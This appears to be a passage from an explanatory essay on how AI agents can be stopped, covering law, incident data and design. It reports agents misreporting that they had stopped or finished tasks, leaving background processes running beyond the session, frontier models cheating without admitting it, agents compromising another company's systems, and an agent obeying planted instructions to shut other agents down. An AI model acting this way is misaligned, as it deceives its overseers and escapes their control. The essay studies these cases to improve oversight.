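How strictly an agent should check who is giving an order depends on what the order does. Anyone can press an escalator's stop button because a needless stop is usually harmless. Pausing an agent is similar if the owner can easily resume it, so a designer could let anyone in a shared channel pause the agent but require proof of identity before it deletes files or changes its administrator. Even so, a hostile person could keep the agent from working by pausing it all day. But a strict identity check would delay an owner who had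 to find a password before stopping the agent.

### What an agent leaves running

Agents can start processes that keep running after the conversation that prompted them has ended. In another experiment by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher asked Ash to keep checking whether a file had changed. Ash started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. When a researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages, they kept doing so for at least nine days. Flux also created a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

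OpenClaw's stop command ends the current run, cancels queued messages and stops any other agents the run has started. Background processes, a form of residual action, need a separate command to stop them, and the user guide says to ask the agent to run it. The user's second attempt to stop the work therefore depends on the model again.

An agent's report that it has stopped is weak evidence that it has. In several of the experiments, agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the computer showed they had not. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it replied again whenever someone new addressed it because it had no way to block incoming messages. Such an announcement is like the light at Three Mile Island, which showed the command sent to the valve instead of the valve's position. To confirm a stop, the owner needs to check the running processes or the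 recent activity in the accounts the agent can use.

Owners can also stop an agent because they misread the situation. Before the nine-day experiment, Flux's owner thought that two agents were stuck in an endless exchange, panicked and took Flux down. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages.

### Approval at every step

Compaction cannot remove consent mode if the program itself enforces it. Many agents already pause and ask their users to approve each important action. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users also have to follow the agent's plan, tools and results, which can appear faster than anyone can review them.

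Asking people to make fewer, larger decisions would help. Yue could have checked a single list of proposed email deletions more carefully than several hundred separate requests.

Mitchell and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI company Hugging Face, also argue that long use of agents weakens the skills needed to supervise them, much as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators. They recommend deliberate pauses that make people think, displays that help them regain an overview, and rotation of reviewers. Their position paper draws on automation research and early studies of AI users, so the case that fatigue is a problem is stronger than the case for any particular remedy.

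Perez cites a 2026 study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which an automatic monitor detected about 95% of an agent's violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred. At five seconds a step, that gives a person about 18 seconds to stop the agent. If the person responded like the supervisor in the driverless train example, with a median response time of nine seconds and a spread of 0.5, about 93% of stops would arrive in time. Someone who needed two minutes would almost never stop it in time, and Yue took at least that long from her first question to her last order. A monitor is therefore more useful if it pauses the agent until the user decides what to do.

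### July 2026: one company stopped the attack and another stopped the agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing compromised Hugging Face's systems. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report from August. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began and seven days after it ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them.

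Hugging Face could protect its own systems before anyone identified the attacker, just as CME's automatic pause in 2010 took effect before anyone had explained the fall in prices. But Hugging Face could not switch off the agents, because another company was running them, and that company did not know for a week after the attack that it needed to stop them.

Supervisors cannot count on the agents to report such problems. Perez cites a July 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The report found that every frontier model it tested had tried to cheat and that none reliably acknowledged it. Supervisors therefore have to detect these problems from records that the agent cannot edit.

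### No stop in four incidents out of five

Perez also looked at how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He had two language models from rival laboratories classify about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. In about 80% of the 1,213 cases that remained after exclusions, nobody and nothing stopped the system.

Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, the models also classified what was missing.

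| Kind of harm or system | What was mostly missing |
|---|---|
| Informational, economic and societal harms, such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores | Clear legal authority to stop the system |
| Physical harms and autonomous systems, such as vehicles and robots | The technical ability to stop it |

This division is plausible. A platform can technically remove a deepfake within seconds, but its staff may not know whether they are allowed or required to. A bystander next to a malfunctioning robot has good reason to stop it but may have no way to do so. If Perez is right, a law that only requires a stop button would help the bystander but not the platform's staff.

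Perez fixed the coding rules in advance, so he could not adjust the categories to suit the results, and a second coder can expose cases in which the rules are ambiguous. But agreement between two language models is weaker evidence than it seems. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so both may misread a news report in the same way, just as the two Patriot batteries reported the same false missile. Agreement shows that the coding is consistent, but checking its accuracy requires comparing it with careful human coding of the same cases.

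The choice of incidents is a bigger problem for the 80% figure. Incidents that someone stopped before they caused harm seldom make the news, so the database probably contains too few successful stops. Reports of harm may also omit that someone later switched the system off. If reports mentioned only two of every three stops, the true share of incidents with a stop would be 30% instead of 20%.

The findings about what was missing are even less certain. To classify a case, a model has to infer from a published account whether a stop was technically possible and who had the authority to order it. Even an expert with access to the company's records might find that difficult. The table is better evidence of a broad pattern than of the exact cause of any one incident.

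Perez also found that stops became more common as systems became more autonomous. This and the finding that autonomous systems often lacked the technical means to be stopped can both be true, because the latter covers only systems that nobody stopped. Autonomous systems also tend to run for longer, so there is still something to stop, whereas a fake image is already finished when the victim first sees it.

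### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The supplier must build in this ability. The organisation that uses the system must arrange the oversight and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

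These duties do not apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, the rules will not cover many agents. A system counts as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is in a listed area such as education or the administration of justice. An assistant that sorts someone's personal email would not normally qualify.

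Article 14 sets no time limit for the halt and does not specify who may order one or how much evidence that person needs. OpenClaw could arguably have met such a requirement on the evening Yue lost her emails, since it had a stop button and a stop word. California's rules for driverless cars are more specific, with limits of 30 seconds and two minutes.

The United States has no general federal law on stopping AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, has not become law. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it. South Korean law provides for the emergency shutdown of intelligent information services, but only when a government agency requests it.

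Perez examined 40 laws, policies and company frameworks from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system. None fully specified how people should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve or when the system may start again. He argues that lawmakers have concentrated on the stop switch and neglected four questions: what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts.

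### Should a stop switch be mandatory?

One argument for a legal requirement is that users usually cannot tell whether an agent has a reliable stop. Perez cites a 2025 review of 30 agents on the market, in which 25 of the developers' entries disclosed no results from internal safety tests and most said almost nothing about how to oversee or stop the agent. Adding a reliable stop after an accident is also harder than designing one in, because by then the agent may hold passwords to many accounts and have jobs running on several computers. If the main thing missing from autonomous systems is a technical means of stopping them, developers are in the best position to supply it.

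Critics of kill switches reply that there is often no single place to put one for an agent. One company may run the model, the user's computer may run the program, and other companies may hold the accounts. If the model's supplier cuts off access, it may stop thousands of harmless agents along with the dangerous one, while scripts the dangerous agent has already started keep running. Ash's model, Kimi K2.5, is open-weight, so people can download it and run it themselves, where the developer can't shut it off. European trading firms, which must also have a kill function, at least know which exchanges hold their orders.

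Perez accepts much of this objection and proposes several stops instead of one. Each company that controls part of an agent would need a way to halt that part, and the government would have emergency powers over the underlying computing infrastructure. He also wants backup channels in case a stop fails, and plans for containing and repairing the damage. This fits the July incident, in which Hugging Face and OpenAI each needed their own stop. But the system would be expensive for small developers, and someone would still have to know which stop to use.

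A second objection concerns people and services that depend on the system. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites a report by the news site Axios that the company had 90 minutes to do this. Those who lost access included organisations using Mythos 5 to defend computer systems against attack. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order.

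That stop was fast but far broader than the order required. Its scope depended on what Anthropic could technically separate, and a company has to arrange that separation long before an emergency. If an agent runs part of a hospital or a power grid, cutting it off suddenly may do more harm than letting it continue for a few minutes. Chemical plant operators already shut some processes down in a fixed order for this reason. An agent that others rely on needs a similar shutdown sequence and a simpler backup that can take over.

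Attackers can also misuse a stop switch, and governments can use it to apply political pressure. The stranger who posed as Chris used false authority. In another experiment by Shapira and colleagues, Ash followed instructions planted by an outsider and tried to get other agents to shut down. The government had real authority over Anthropic, but it pointed to one method of bypassing the safeguards and published no specific security finding. Anthropic said the method was narrow and already known, and no one had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe systems, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Such a process could discourage abuse, but a full hearing before every stop would take far longer than an emergency allows. One compromise is to allow a short stop on limited evidence and require stronger evidence to extend it.

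Even an ideal stop switch works only if someone presses it. Perez describes an accident on 27 February 2026 at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where an escalator caught a man's shirt and tightened it around his throat. The stop button was marked and working, anyone was allowed to use it, and the danger was in plain view, but riders passed for more than 20 minutes without pressing it, until a transit employee did. The man died ten days later.

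A legal requirement would therefore be more useful if it covered the whole override, not just the stop button. Regulators could ask a developer to show how long an ordinary user, away from the computer and without special instructions, takes to stop a running agent and confirm that nothing it started is still active. Nuclear regulators already ask plants to time their crews in this way. OpenClaw would have failed this test on the evening of Yue's accident, even though it had a stop button.
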